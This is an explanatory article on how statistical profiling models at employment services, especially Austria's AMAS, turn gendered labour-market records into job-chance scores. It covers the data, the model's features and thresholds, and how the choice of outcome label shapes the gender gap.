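# How job-prediction algorithms reproduce gender gaps in the labour market

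## Gender differences in employment records and how a model learns them

Public employment services register people who are out of work, advise them, and pay for training or subsidised jobs. Places on the better courses are scarce, so the services have to decide who gets help first and what kind. In several countries, a statistical model now informs that decision. The model uses a person's records to estimate how likely they are to find work or stay unemployed, and the service sorts its clients by the result, a practice called profiling. *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions* (Zezulka and Genin, 2024) lists Australia, the Netherlands and Flanders among the places that do this, and Austria's employment service developed its own system, AMAS. Job platforms use related models to match people with vacancies.

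Job-prediction models use what happened to earlier people with similar records to predict what will happen to the next person, without any theory of the labour market. Women's and men's records have differed for decades, in ways that have much to do with who looks after children. Some gap between predictions for women and men should therefore be expected even if nobody has made a mistake. It is harder to determine what the gap consists of, which depends on what the records contain.

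### What the records contain

Austria's social-insurance database is a useful example because economists have worked with it for years. Kleven, Landais and colleagues (2024), in *Do Family Policies Reduce Gender Inequality?*, report that it includes periods of employment, the employer, yearly earnings, benefits received, sex, year of birth and nationality. It records earnings only up to the ceiling for contributions, which truncates the figures for about 5 per cent of workers, and it excludes civil servants, farmers and the self-employed. Only women's records include the dates of their children's births. To identify the fathers, Kleven and colleagues used a separate register of child-benefit claims, which let them match about 90 per cent of the children born between 1995 and 2012.

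Employment records also contain little detail on working hours. *When Gender Trumps Skills* (Reiter and Spitzer, 2026) followed Austrian parents day by day through linked registers, but could not include part-time work in the daily histories because the part-time entry is yearly, covers only the main employer, and is blank for years that consist mostly of parental leave. The data also allow only one status per day, and a marginal job (one paying no more than €551.10 a month in 2025) takes precedence over leave, so a mother who works a few hours a week during her leave appears as a marginal worker.

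Such conventions can change the figures considerably. According to Statistik Austria's *Arbeitsmarkt 2025* (2026), 79.3 per cent of Austrian women with children under 15 were in work in 2025. The figure falls to 71.8 per cent when those on parental leave with a job to return to are left out. For fathers, the same exclusion changes the figure by 0.3 percentage points.

### Breaks, hours and occupations

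Men's and women's employment records differ most after a first birth. In the years before it, about 90 per cent of both women and men in Reiter and Spitzer's data were in work. Over the three years after it, mothers took an average of 416 days of paid leave and fathers took nine. Of the mothers, 25.6 per cent were back at work after one year, 49.5 per cent after two and 54.5 per cent after three. The samples are small, with 113 mothers and 122 fathers in the leave figures, but even the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for mothers (354 to 478 days) is far above the fathers' average.

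For the workforce as a whole, Statistik Austria has the following figures.

| Austria, 2025 | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| In work, ages 15–64, without people on parental leave | 69.1% | 77.6% |
| The same, converted to full-time equivalents | 52.8% | 75.4% |
| Part-time, as a share of everyone in work | 49.8% | 14.0% |
| Parents of children under 15: in work | 71.8% | 91.4% |
| Parents of children under 15: part-time, as a share of those in work | 74.0% | 8.6% |
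| Employees working under 12 hours a week | 6.9% | 3.2% |
| Unemployment rate | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Long-term unemployed, as a share of the labour force | 1.2% | 1.5% |

Of the women working part-time, 39.9 per cent gave caring for children or dependent adults as the reason, compared with 8.5 per cent of the men. The gap in part-time work is smaller across the EU, where 27.8 per cent of employed women and 7.7 per cent of employed men worked part-time in 2024, according to the Eurostat figures in EU Reporter's *Women at work* (2026). Germany's rates are close to Austria's, with more than half of women and one man in seven working part-time, according to the Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Female employment at record high* (2026).

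Women and men do different jobs. In Austria men hold 90.8 per cent of craft jobs, while women hold 69.4 per cent of clerical jobs and 66.1 per cent of those in services and sales. A model that uses a person's last occupation therefore also gets a fair amount of information about that person's sex.

### Which gaps have closed

Some of these differences have shrunk. The gap between Austrian men's and women's employment rates, again excluding people on leave, fell from 24.6 percentage points in 1995 to 8.5 in 2025. Among people with children under 15, it fell from 42.1 points to 19.6. But the rise in women's employment came almost entirely from part-time work, and the part-time share among working mothers rose from 40.9 to 74.0 per cent over the same period. The gap is still 22.6 points when measured in full-time equivalents.

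The EU's gender employment gap was 10 percentage points in 2024, only 1.1 points less than in 2014, according to Eurostat data in Luxtoday's *Gender and disability gaps in the EU labour market remain deep* (2025). The gap grows with family size. Among parents with a medium level of education and three or more children, 58.9 per cent of women and 91.9 per cent of men had jobs, according to Eurostat figures in Cyprus Mail's *Education level determines gender employment gap for parents in EU* (2026).

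Unemployment rates are the clearest case of convergence, and in Austria women's rate is now lower than men's. A model of unemployed people can still find a gender difference, because the unemployment rate depends on both how many people enter unemployment and how many leave it, while a profiling model deals only with people who have already entered. *Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (Zezulka and Genin, 2023) gives the example of Germany, where women are less likely than men to become unemployed but also less likely to find a job once unemployed.

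A made-up example shows how the unemployment rate can hide this. Suppose that each month 3 in 1,000 employed men lose their jobs and 7.5 per cent of unemployed men find one, while for women the figures are 2 in 1,000 and 5 per cent. Both groups settle at an unemployment rate of about 3.8 per cent, but an unemployed man is 1.5 times as likely as an unemployed woman to find work in a given month. A model trained on the service's clients would learn that difference.

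People can also leave unemployment by giving up the search for work, and statisticians then count them as outside the labour force. In 2024, 75.3 per cent of women aged 20 to 64 in the EU were working or looking for work, compared with 85.5 per cent of men, according to the Council of the EU. In Austria in 2025, some 91,300 people neither sought nor wanted a job because of caring responsibilities, and 95 per cent of them were women. These figures do not show how many people left the labour force from unemployment. A woman who stops looking for work to nurse a parent lowers the unemployment rate, and the records of past clients used to train a model list her as someone who did not find a job.

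### The child penalty

Economists use the term "child penalty" for the percentage by which women's earnings fall behind men's because of children. Kleven and colleagues estimate that in Austria, mothers' earnings have fallen 50 per cent relative to fathers' ten years after a first birth.

To get there, they line up every career around the year of the first birth. They then run a regression of yearly earnings, separately for women and men, on three sets of indicators: years before or after the birth, age, and calendar year. The age terms absorb the ordinary growth of pay over a career, and the calendar terms absorb the state of the economy. What remains in the term for year ten is the effect of being ten years past the birth, compared with the year just before it. The method depends on people having their first child at different ages, since otherwise nothing would separate the effect of the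 child from the effect of getting older. The last step turns euros into a percentage:

P(t) = effect of being t years past the birth ÷ average earnings predicted without that effect

If the regression predicts that a group of mothers would earn €24,000 without the effect of having a child, and that effect is minus €12,000, then the penalty P is −0.5. The calculation includes people with no earnings, so the penalty combines the earnings lost when mothers stop working, work fewer days, or earn less per day worked. The database doesn't record hours, so a move to part-time work shows up as lower daily pay.

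The exact figure of 50 per cent deserves some caution. The method assumes that people who had children earlier and later would otherwise have followed similar paths, once age and year are accounted for. *Identification of Child Penalties* (2026) finds biases in this framework even in its simplest form, with one group of parents, one comparison group and two periods. The evidence for the general pattern is much stronger. In *The Child Penalty Atlas*, Kleven, Landais and Leite Mariante examined employment in 134 countries and found that in most of them women's and men's paths run parallel until parenthood and then diverge permanently, though the size of the gap varies enormously.

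The Austrian pattern has also persisted through decades of family policy. Since 1961 the state has introduced paid parental leave and repeatedly extended it, and nursery attendance among one- and two-year-olds has risen from under 2 per cent in the early 1970s to about 25 per cent. Kleven and colleagues find that these changes had virtually no effect on the convergence of women's and men's earnings. A pattern that a model learns from ten-year-old records may therefore well still hold.

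### How a model turns records into a probability

Supervised learning fits a rule to past cases whose outcomes are known. An employment service, for example, might have files on several thousand people who registered three years ago. Each file contains *features*, which are pieces of information available on the day of registration. In this example there is only one, the number of days the person had worked in the previous four years. Each file also has an *outcome label*, which is 1 if the person found work within six months and 0 if not. The service finds the rule that best predicts the label from the feature, then applies it to people who register today, whose outcomes are not yet known.

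Logistic regression is the standard way of doing this. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results with a constant to get a sum z, and converts z into a probability p:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The x's are the features and the b's are the weights. The graph of p against z is a flattened S that stays between 0 and 1 however large or small z becomes. A computer chooses the weights that make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible, so people who found work tend to get high values of p and the others low ones.

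Suppose the fitted rule is z = −1.2 + 0.0015 × days worked. A person with 1,200 days gets z = 0.6 and a probability of 65 per cent. Another person has the same history except for 416 days of parental leave, which the service doesn't count as work. She has 784 days, z is just below zero, and her probability is 49 per cent. If the service has set a *threshold* at 50 per cent, the two people land in different groups, even though the rule doesn't include sex. Because the curve is S-shaped, the same break lowers people's probabilities by different amounts. In a fuller model, someone who would otherwise have stood at 95 per cent would drop only to 91.

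A threshold can turn a small difference in predicted probabilities into a large difference in predicted outcomes. If every woman had a probability of 49 per cent and every man 51, the average gap would be two points, but a threshold of 50 would put all the women on one side and all the men on the other. A milder version of this effect appears in Zezulka and Genin's study of Swiss records of people who registered as unemployed in 2003. They counted people as long-term unemployed if they stayed unemployed for twelve months without a break from the start of a labour-market programme, or from an assumed start date if they received none. A high probability is therefore unfavourable. In the full data, 43.6 per cent of women and 39.7 per cent of men became long-term unemployed, a gap of 3.9 points. They fitted a logistic regression on half of a narrower sample from the German-speaking cantons and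 tested it on the other half, 32,148 people. With a threshold of 50 per cent, the share predicted to become long-term unemployed was 11.6 points higher among women than among men.

The two gaps come from somewhat different groups of people, so their ratio is only a rough guide. Among both women and men with a given predicted probability of staying unemployed, roughly that share did. Much of the widening must therefore come from converting the probabilities into yes-or-no predictions. The model classified about 64 to 65 per cent of people correctly, which is typical of such models elsewhere, and misclassified more than a third.

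### Where a gap in predictions comes from

People often put a gap like this down to "biased data", a phrase that covers at least three different troubles with different remedies.

The gap may reflect a real difference. Unemployed women may take longer to find work because nurseries close early, employers are wary of a long break, or everyone involved expects the mother to stay at home. This is structural inequality, a lasting difference between groups that comes from institutions, norms and past treatment rather than errors in the data. A model that reproduces it works as its builders intended. The Swiss file covers about 100,000 people, enough to estimate the 3.9-point gap to within a few tenths of a point either way in a typical sample. Data on a million people would make the estimate steadier but would not remove the gap.

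The outcome may also be mismeasured. If a service took its label from the Austrian social-insurance database alone, a client who opened a shop or joined the civil service would disappear from the data and be labelled "did not find work". If women and men make such moves at different rates, part of the predicted gap is an artefact of the missing data. This flaw could well make men's prospects look worse than they are, because 13.4 per cent of working men in Austria are self-employed, compared with 8.8 per cent of working women. More records with the same flaw would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error either.

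An unrepresentative sample causes a different problem. If the past cases include very few mothers returning from leave, the weights will mostly describe other people, but the model will still apply them to returning mothers. More data fixes this only if it comes from the underrepresented group, so ten times as many records of men coming out of full-time jobs would not help.

### Two views of an accurate forecast

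Suppose, then, that the label is sound and the sample complete, and the model still gives women a worse forecast. Is that a fault?

On one view, it is useful for a model to learn gender differences. Zezulka and Genin argue that accurate predictions ought to help a government that wants to reduce unjust inequalities. If women are at higher risk of long-term unemployment, an employment service that wants to help those at highest risk needs to know that. If its forecasts hid the difference, the service would send fewer women to its courses.

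The opposing view concerns what happens when a fact about society becomes a person's score. The service will read the 49 per cent score of the woman in the example above as a fact about her, but the division of labour that lowered it has little to do with her ability. Reiter and Spitzer had numeracy test scores for the parents in their study. Higher-skilled mothers took 415 days of paid leave on average, and lower-skilled mothers took 423. The groups were small enough that the study could have missed a modest difference, but length of leave looks like a very poor guide to ability.

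Defenders of the forecast can fairly argue that it was never meant to measure ability and that it partly reflects choice. Of the Austrians who work part-time because of care, 69.7 per cent told Statistik Austria that they wanted to do the caring themselves, while 13.3 per cent could find no suitable childcare or other care service and 11.4 per cent thought it too expensive. But 93.5 per cent of this group are women, and individual preference alone probably doesn't explain such a large imbalance. Kleven and colleagues suspect that strong norms in favour of maternal care are one reason why new nurseries had so little effect.

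The disagreement is sharpest over what the service should do with the score. Zezulka and Genin distinguish policy "doves", who would give training to the people at highest risk, from "hawks", who would withhold it from them as hopeless cases. With the same accurate forecast, women would get more help under the doves and less under the hawks, who would in effect penalise them for their care work. The hawks must also assume that people with poor prospects gain little from support, which the forecast cannot show. It is based on what happened to similar people with whatever help they got at the time. If that help was poor, their bad results are weak evidence of what a better course would have done.

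## How the Austrian model turned records into job-chance scores

In 2015, Austria's employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), began to rethink how it looks after its clients. Long-term joblessness had stayed high even after the economy picked up, and the AMS believed that its courses and subsidies were achieving less than before. It hired Synthesis Forschung, a research company in Vienna, to build AMAS, a model to forecast each client's chances of finding work. After tests in 2018 and 2019, the AMS planned to use it nationwide from January 2021, but the data protection authority objected and the launch stalled.

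*Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018) describes Synthesis's method and includes one of its equations. For *Die Eignung des AMS-Profiling als Instrument für einen effektiveren Einsatz arbeitsmarktpolitischer Maßnahmen*, Eppel, Huemer and colleagues (2022) rebuilt AMAS at the economic research institute WIFO to test whether the AMS's plans for it made sense. Both papers give the same data and thresholds, but they differ on how the model calculated a person's score.

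### The records and the thirteen features

AMAS needed no new data because the AMS already had a data warehouse. According to *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020), clients report some of the information in it when they register and in later contacts with the service. The social insurance institutions supply the rest, including employment histories based on employers' reports. The law also lets the AMS collect data on how employers recruit, but AMAS used none of it. If the firms in a district avoided hiring mothers, that would show up in AMAS only as a low success rate among mothers.

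The AMS handles about 1.2 million *cases* a year, where a case is one spell as a registered client. Synthesis could use only cases whose outcomes were already known, so it built the 2018 version of the model on cases from 2015 and 2016. The AMS updated the data every year, but a client's score was always based on people who had looked for work a few years earlier.

Eppel and colleagues count thirteen features in the model. The table lists them with their categories and, on the right, the weights from the equation Holl and colleagues published. The first category in each row is the reference category, which has a weight of zero.

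| Feature | Categories | Weights after the first category |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | man; woman | −0.14 |
| Age | under 30; 30–49; 50 or over | −0.13; −0.70 |
| Citizenship | Austria; other EU country; elsewhere | +0.16; −0.05 |
| Education | compulsory schooling at most; apprenticeship or vocational middle school; school-leaving exam (Matura) or higher | +0.28; +0.01 |
| Health impairment | no; yes | −0.67 |
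| Care obligations (women only) | no; yes | −0.15 |
| Occupation | services; production | +0.17 |
| Days worked in the last four years | at least 75%; under 75% | −0.74 |
| Years with an AMS case, out of the last four | none; one; two; three or four | +0.65; +1.19; +1.98 |
| Longest earlier case | under 180 days; 180 days or more | −0.80 |
| Most intensive earlier AMS support | none; supportive measure; training; subsidised job | −0.57; −0.21; −0.43 |
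| Local job market | five types of district, from 1 (best) to 5 | −0.34; −0.18; −0.83; −0.82 |
| Length of the current case | twelve stages | separate calculation for each |

The model used coarse categories. A school-leaver with a Matura and a surgeon fell in the same education category, and every occupation was classed as either production or services. Synthesis measured days worked over a period of 1,370 days, and a person needed at least 1,028 days of work to be in the more favourable of two groups. Only jobs with full social insurance counted, and with few exceptions they had to be unsubsidised. The AMS inferred care obligations from women's insurance records instead of asking about them.

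Earlier spells of unemployment raise the score, and it rises further the more years they occurred in. This is probably because someone who has registered in three of the last four years has also left the register several times, as waiters and builders in seasonal jobs do every year. One long spell, however, lowers the score.

### Two outcomes, four populations and twelve stages

AMAS gave every client two job-chance scores. The short-term score was the probability of at least 90 days in unsubsidised work within seven months, and the long-term score was the probability of at least 180 days within 24 months. Clients with a short-term score above 66 per cent went into the high group, those with a long-term score below 25 per cent went into the low group, and everyone else went into the middle group.

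The AMS (2019) told the digital-rights organisation epicenter.works that it had set the thresholds so far apart to leave doubtful cases in the middle group. It explained that over 75 per cent of the forecasts had proved right in both the top and the bottom third of scores, but fewer towards the middle. Allhutter and colleagues had inferred from the 2018 documentation that Synthesis picked the thresholds using a statistical formula that balances the two kinds of correct forecast, and they point out that the AMS's later explanation contradicts this.

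The developers also had to decide how to handle gaps in the records. Someone missing from the Austrian insurance data for a year may have been abroad or at school, so it would be wrong to count that as a year of failed job searching. Holl and colleagues therefore divided clients into four populations. The main one consists of people with a continuous insurance record over the four years before they registered. The other three are young people starting out, recent migrants, and everyone else with a fragmented record, such as people returning to work after a break.

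According to Eppel and colleagues, 150 days of gaps in four years were enough to remove someone from the main population. Time in education or on a partner's insurance counted towards the total, so a woman who spent half a year at home, insured through her husband, would be classed as having a fragmented record. For people with incomplete records, AMAS dropped two features, the days they had worked and the length of their earlier cases, so a good work history before the gap helped them less. Marte-Huainigg (2020) puts the share of clients without complete records at about 30 per cent in *Arbeitsmarktchancen Assistenz-System*, a set of slides for training AMS staff.

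On the day of registration, 4 per cent of cases with complete records scored in the low range and 32 per cent in the high range. Of some 8,000 cases with fragmented records in Vienna, 29 per cent scored in the low range and practically none in the high range. Vienna's job market may explain part of this difference, since the 4 per cent figure covers the whole country.

Scores also fell as unemployment went on. AMAS had separate calculations for the start of a case and for 3, 6, 9, 12, 15, 18, 21, 24, 30, 36 and 48 months later. It compared a client who had been unemployed for a year only with earlier clients who were still unemployed after a year, and the seven- or 24-month prediction period ran from that point. Among cases with complete records, the share in the low range rose to 45 per cent after 12 months and 65 per cent after 24. With two outcomes, four populations and twelve stages,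 AMAS had 96 models. The AMS recalculated every client's scores at the turn of each month.

### A table of past success rates

According to Eppel and colleagues, AMAS used a simpler method than the logistic regression described in the previous section. It grouped earlier clients who had exactly the same combination of features and calculated the share of each group that had reached the outcome. A new client's score was the share for the group with the same combination. If 25 of the 50 earlier clients in a group had found enough work, every new client with that combination scored 50 per cent.

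Marte-Huainigg's slides include the real record of a 42-year-old electrical engineer in Salzburg who had been registered for between nine and twelve months. AMAS encoded his record as MAUT30MP00211211, which stands for male, Austrian, aged 30 to 49, Matura or higher, production, no care obligations and no health impairment. The next four digits, 2112, mean that he had worked less than 75 per cent of the time, had a case in one of the four years, had been registered for at least 180 days in a row, and had taken an AMS training course. The last two digits show that his district was of the best type for both outcomes. Earlier clients with the same string had a success rate of 25 per cent in the short term and 36 per cent in the long term, so he belonged to the middle group.

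The four parts of the work history can combine in 50 ways, and multiplying these by the categories of the other features gives 108,000 possible combinations at any one stage. But only women could have care obligations in AMAS, so sex and care together have three possible values instead of four, which reduces the total to 81,000. Marte-Huainigg reports that about 30,500 of these combinations contained at least one case and about 7,700 contained more than ten.

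When a combination of features had fewer than ten cases, Synthesis dropped features one at a time until the group was big enough. The score then depended on which features it dropped. Women and men in that part of the table shared a score if Synthesis dropped sex, and mothers shared one with other women if it dropped care obligations first.

Ten cases are still very few. If seven out of ten earlier clients found work, the rate is 70 per cent and everyone with that combination goes into the high group. If one of the seven had missed the target by a day, the rate would be 60 per cent and everyone with that combination would go into the middle group. If the true success rate is 65 per cent, chance alone typically moves the result for ten people by about 15 percentage points in either direction.

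Holl and colleagues give a different account, in which a logistic regression produces the score and the observed success rates can be used to improve it further. Allhutter and colleagues worked from that documentation and therefore call regression the most fundamental component of the system. Eppel and colleagues state that AMAS did not estimate chances by regression, and that the developers used it only to illustrate the influence of single features. Their account is more convincing because it came later and fits Marte-Huainigg's training material, which includes counts of occupied combinations. Even Holl and colleagues include only combinations with at least ten cases when they report the model's accuracy, which makes much more sense for a table of success rates than for an equation.

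The published equation subtracts 0.14 from z for every woman, whatever her other characteristics. A table of success rates has no such fixed amount, because sex can interact with every other feature. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the success rate among young Austrians with an apprenticeship is 73 per cent for women and 71 per cent for men, while among people over 50 in weak districts it is 20 per cent for women and 35 per cent for men. AMAS would reproduce both differences. The −0.14 is therefore at best a kind of average, and nobody can read the size of AMAS's gender gap from it.

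Eppel and colleagues used regressions for their replica, which, they note, avoids basing a score on a handful of people. The original thresholds made their high and low groups too small, so they lowered the upper one from 66 to 55 per cent and raised the lower one from 25 to 30 to get groups of about the right size. A plausible explanation is that success rates in combinations with few people vary widely by chance, which pushes more people past the thresholds, while a regression smooths out much of this variation.

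### Three people in the published equation

The equation is still the best way to see how features add up to a score. It covers one of the 96 models, which predicts the short-term outcome at the start of a case in the main population. When epicenter.works asked for the others, the AMS replied that documenting them would cost about €4,500.

The calculation starts from a constant of 0.10, which is the value of z for a person in the first category of every row in the table. This person is a healthy Austrian man under 30 who has no more than compulsory schooling, works in services in the best type of district, and has at least 1,028 days of work behind him and no earlier case. Converting 0.10 into a probability gives him a score of 52 per cent. If he had finished an apprenticeship, z would be 0.38 and his score would be 59 per cent.

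If he has instead been unemployed once before, for less than 180 days and without any support measure, that adds 0.65. The table compares him with two women whose records match his except for sex and care obligations.

| | z | Short-term score | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 0.10 + 0.65 = 0.75 | 68% | High |
| Woman without care obligations | 0.75 − 0.14 = 0.61 | 65% | Middle |
| Woman with care obligations | 0.61 − 0.15 = 0.46 | 61% | Middle |

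The women would fall into the low group only if their long-term score were below 25 per cent, which is very unlikely for people with a better than even chance of 90 days' work in seven months.

The scores in this example are close to the threshold, unlike most people's. In this equation, sex alone changes a person's group only if the man's score is between 66 and about 69 per cent. For a woman with care obligations, the group changes if the man's score is between 66 and about 72 per cent. Outside these ranges, the women would score lower than the man but be in the same group.

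The overall gap was much larger than such narrow bands suggest. Holl and colleagues report that, among cases with complete records, 39 per cent of men's and 21 per cent of women's had scores in the high range at the start, while 3 per cent of men's and 5 per cent of women's were in the low range. Unless implausibly many men scored just above 66 per cent, most of the 18-point difference in the high range must have come from something other than the weight for being a woman. Women may more often have had features with large negative weights, such as few days worked, whose weight of −0.74 is over five times as large as that for being a woman. They also work less often in production, which raises the score. The success rates behind the real scores may also have reflected interactions that the equation leaves out.

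In its reply to epicenter.works, the AMS accepted that prejudices in the labour market reappear in AMAS, but argued that removing them would distort the results. It gave the example of a 52-year-old academic who loses his job after a health crisis and can no longer practise his profession. On his education and career alone he would have excellent prospects, but the AMS thought he would hardly feel taken seriously if his adviser told him so. This is a fair point about age and illness, but less obviously about sex, because age and illness each weigh nearly five times as much as sex in the published equation.

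### What each group was to receive

The AMS wanted to concentrate on the middle group, whereas employment services in many countries use profiling to find the people at greatest risk and help them early. According to Eppel and colleagues, the AMS expected clients in the high group to find work by themselves and planned to offer them few courses and no wage subsidies. Clients in the middle group would see their advisers most often and have access to nearly every kind of support. Those in the low group would mainly get a new, cheaper counselling service run by outside organisations, because the AMS believed that expensive courses and subsidised jobs did too little for them. Priority groups such as people over 50 and people with disabilities would remain eligible for support whatever their score. Unemployment benefit did not depend on the score.

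A lower score could therefore be an advantage, and both women in the example would have been offered more support than the man. In Zezulka and Genin's terms, the AMS was a "dove" at the upper threshold and a "hawk" at the lower one.

### Rules and advisers

Fixed rules overrode the score for some clients. The AMS put anyone over 18 with a firm job offer into the high group. Everyone under 18 went into the middle group, because the law requires them to be in education or training. Clients aged 18 to 24 could not be put in the low group, because the state guarantees them a training place. A client's group also stayed the same during a course, even though AMAS kept updating the percentages. These rules depended on accurate entries, and Marte-Huainigg warns staff that an out-of-date job offer in the system could falsify a forecast.

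The AMS described the score as a "second opinion". Advisers saw both percentages and the resulting group, and they could move a client up or down and record their reasons. They were supposed to consider what the data left out, such as motivation, informal skills and personal contacts. *Arbeitsmarktchancen*, a 2019 AMS guide to answering clients' questions, suggests telling a client who doubts the result that the adviser's judgement always counts for more than the computer's.

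Advisers could not override the rules on job offers and age, and an external assessment of a client's prospects, the *Perspektivencheck*, could overrule advisers.

Advisers also had limited means of checking a score. For clients with complete records, they saw a short text naming features that stood out. The guide allowed them to present the two most important features to the client as the criteria that had most affected the result, but Marte-Huainigg cautions in her slides that the named features are not the cause of the classification. That caution is closer to how AMAS worked, because a success rate from a table comes from the whole combination of features and does not show how much of a woman's score is due to her sex, her children or her last job.

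The AMS set internal performance targets by group, including one for the effectiveness of training in the middle group. According to Marte-Huainigg, the 2020 targets used only the groups that the computer had assigned, even when an adviser had corrected them. An adviser who moved a mother from the low group to the middle one could change what she was offered, but she still counted in the low group for those targets.

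## What counts as success: the outcome a model is trained to predict

Before Synthesis could calculate anyone's success rate, it had to agree with the AMS on what success meant. Other employment services define it differently. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Kern, Bach and colleagues, 2021) reports that models in Belgium, Denmark and the Netherlands predict long-term unemployment, while Ireland's predicts whether people leave unemployment for a job. US states predict which claimants will use up their benefit entitlement. A person can do well on one of these outcomes and badly on another. If women and men tend to do well on different outcomes, the choice of outcome can widen, shrink or reverse the gender gap, even before anyone chooses the model's input variables.

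According to *Beurteilung Arbeitsuchender mithilfe eines Algorithmus* (2019), a letter from the AMS to the Austrian ombud for equal treatment, the algorithm's developers tested features against several measures of later employment and kept two of those measures.

### Days in work

Both of AMAS's labels are based on a client's days in work. Holl and colleagues add up these days over the whole period, so 90 days can come from one job or from five. They then convert the total to a yes or no, so 89 days counts as a failure, while 90 and 210 days count equally as successes.

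The short-term label depends mostly on how quickly someone finds work. Someone who starts a permanent job on day 122 can work only 89 days within the 210-day window and counts as a failure. Under the long-term label, a person can start as late as day 541 and still succeed, because it requires work on a quarter of the days instead of 43 per cent. But it is harder to meet for people whose jobs don't last. A waiter who works a 100-day season and finds no other work in the two years counts as a success under the short-term label but a failure under the long-term one.

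Neither definition mentions hours or pay. Marte-Huainigg describes the target as a "volume" of employment, but she gives it in months. A day in a job of 15 hours a week therefore seems to have counted as much as a day in a full-time job. This favours women, half of whom work part-time in Austria, yet AMAS still gave them lower scores. A label that required full-time work, or a wage someone could live on, would probably have produced a wider gap.

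The published definitions don't make clear whether some jobs counted as successes. For the work-history feature, Holl and colleagues count only jobs with full social insurance, but for the outcome they require only that the work be unsubsidised. If marginal jobs met that requirement, a mother who took one was recorded as a success in the training data, even though the job added nothing to her work history when she next registered; otherwise she was recorded as a failure. Marte-Huainigg says that jobs with a wage subsidy or an apprenticeship subsidy counted towards the work history, but doesn't say whether they also counted towards the outcome. She reports that the AMS extended the outcome to include presumed jobs abroad. Before that, a client who found work across the border in Bavaria was presumably recorded as a failure.

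It is also unclear from the documents on the original AMAS whether time on parental leave counted as employment. Suppose a woman finds a job in her first month and goes on maternity leave 60 days later, keeping her contract. When Eppel and colleagues rebuilt AMAS, they counted self-employment and active unsubsidised jobs, but not continuing jobs held by people receiving maternity or childcare benefit. She would fail the short-term test under their rule but pass it under a rule that counted contracts. The choice of rule affects women far more than men.

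### Time on the register

German law defines long-term unemployment as more than a year of continuous unemployment. Kern and colleagues applied this label to 643,690 spells that began between 2010 and 2016. The label is based on how long the employment service records someone as unemployed, and a spell can end without a job because people sometimes stop coming. Training schemes do not interrupt a spell, nor do illness or other gaps of up to six weeks. A woman on a 14-month retraining course is therefore counted as long-term unemployed even though she is doing what the service asked of her.

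In their Swiss study, Zezulka and Genin count the twelve months from the start of a labour-market programme, but they note that Körtner and Bach (2023) count from registration. Someone who starts a course five months after registering and finds a job eight months later is long-term unemployed if the count begins at registration, but not if it begins with the course. The Swiss data also track people's employment status, so someone who stops looking for work probably still counts as unemployed.

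| | AMAS | German study | Swiss study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time work | Each day counts in full | Ends the spell if the person stops being registered as unemployed | Hours play no part |
| Marginal jobs | Unclear | Same rule as part-time work | Unclear |
| Short contracts | Days add up across jobs | A gap of up to six weeks does not end the spell | A recorded job breaks the twelve months |
| Subsidised jobs | Do not count, with possible exceptions | Taking part in a scheme for the unemployed does not end the spell | Unclear |
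| Parental leave | Unclear | A leave of more than six weeks would end the spell | Unclear |
| Leaving the labour force | Counts as failure | Ends the spell, so can count as a good outcome | Probably counts as unemployment |

The last row may matter most for the gender gap. A woman who stops looking for work after four months to care for a parent counts as a failure under both AMAS labels, but in the German data she counts as having avoided long-term unemployment.

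In 2016, 12.8 per cent of the German spells became long-term, and the share was about one percentage point higher among women than among men. The Swiss gap was 3.9 points. The labels are a plausible reason for the contrast, but not the only possible one, because the studies also cover different countries, years and age groups. Unemployed women in Germany are less likely than men to find a job, but the gap in long-term unemployment could still be small if enough women leave the register without finding one.

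Something similar may explain an odd result in AMAS. The AMS told the ombud that being a woman lowered the score in most situations but raised it in long spells, because after a certain time women were more likely to start a job than the men in the reference group. Women who had stopped looking in the first few months counted as failures in the calculation for the start of a case, but by the twelfth month they had dropped out of the comparison, which left the women still looking.

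### Twenty invented records

The table below uses invented records for ten women and ten men who register on the same day. It shows whether each history counts as a good outcome under four labels, assuming that the 15-hour job takes people off the register.

| What happened next (invented) | Women | Men | 90 days' work in 7 months | 180 days' work in 24 months | Off the register within a year | Any job within a year |
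|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time job from day 31, kept | 3 | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Full-time job from day 31 to day 150, then none | 1 | 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Job of 15 hours a week from day 271, kept | 3 | 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Left the register on day 120 to care for a relative, no job | 2 | 0 | No | No | Yes | No |
| On the register for two years, no job | 1 | 3 | No | No | No | No |
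| Women with a good outcome | 10 | – | 4 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Men with a good outcome | – | 10 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 7 |

Men do better than women on AMAS's short-term label, by six to four, but women do better on its long-term label, by six to five. Women's lead is larger if success means leaving the register within a year, which is roughly the German study's definition. If success means finding any job within a year, men and women do equally well.

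Counting hours changes the result again. The 15-hour-a-week job provides 450 days of work within the two years, but that equals only about 169 full-time days at 40 hours a week. If the long-term label required 180 full-time days, three women and four men would qualify, putting the men ahead.

Models trained on these different columns would differ on which sex has the better prospects, even if each were perfectly accurate. The numbers are made up for illustration, but a lead for women is plausible. An audit of Viennese records found a higher re-employment rate among young women.

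### Past help inside the outcome

People often read a job-chance score as the chance of finding work without help. But some of the earlier clients behind the score had taken courses or received wage subsidies, and their results include whatever those did for them. For any group of similar clients:

observed success rate = (share helped × success rate with help) + (share not helped × success rate without help)

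Suppose women and men with the same record both have a 40 per cent chance of success without a course and a 60 per cent chance with one. If advisers sent 40 per cent of the women and 10 per cent of the men on the course, the recorded success rates would be 48 per cent for women and 42 per cent for men. The model would learn a six-point gender gap that came entirely from the advisers' decisions.

The AMS set targets that gave women a disproportionate share of support. The 2019 letter said this would continue, though not necessarily at the earlier level of 50 per cent. Women's outcomes in the Austrian records therefore probably reflect more help than men's do.

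That doesn't necessarily make their scores too high. A woman who spends the first five months of her case in training has only about 60 days left in the seven-month window, so she fails the short-term test even if she starts a job the day after her course ends. Under the long-term label, she has more than a year and a half left to benefit from the training. The same course could therefore lower women's short-term success rate and raise their long-term one. AMAS could not adjust for this, because its feature for AMS support covered only the four years before the current case.

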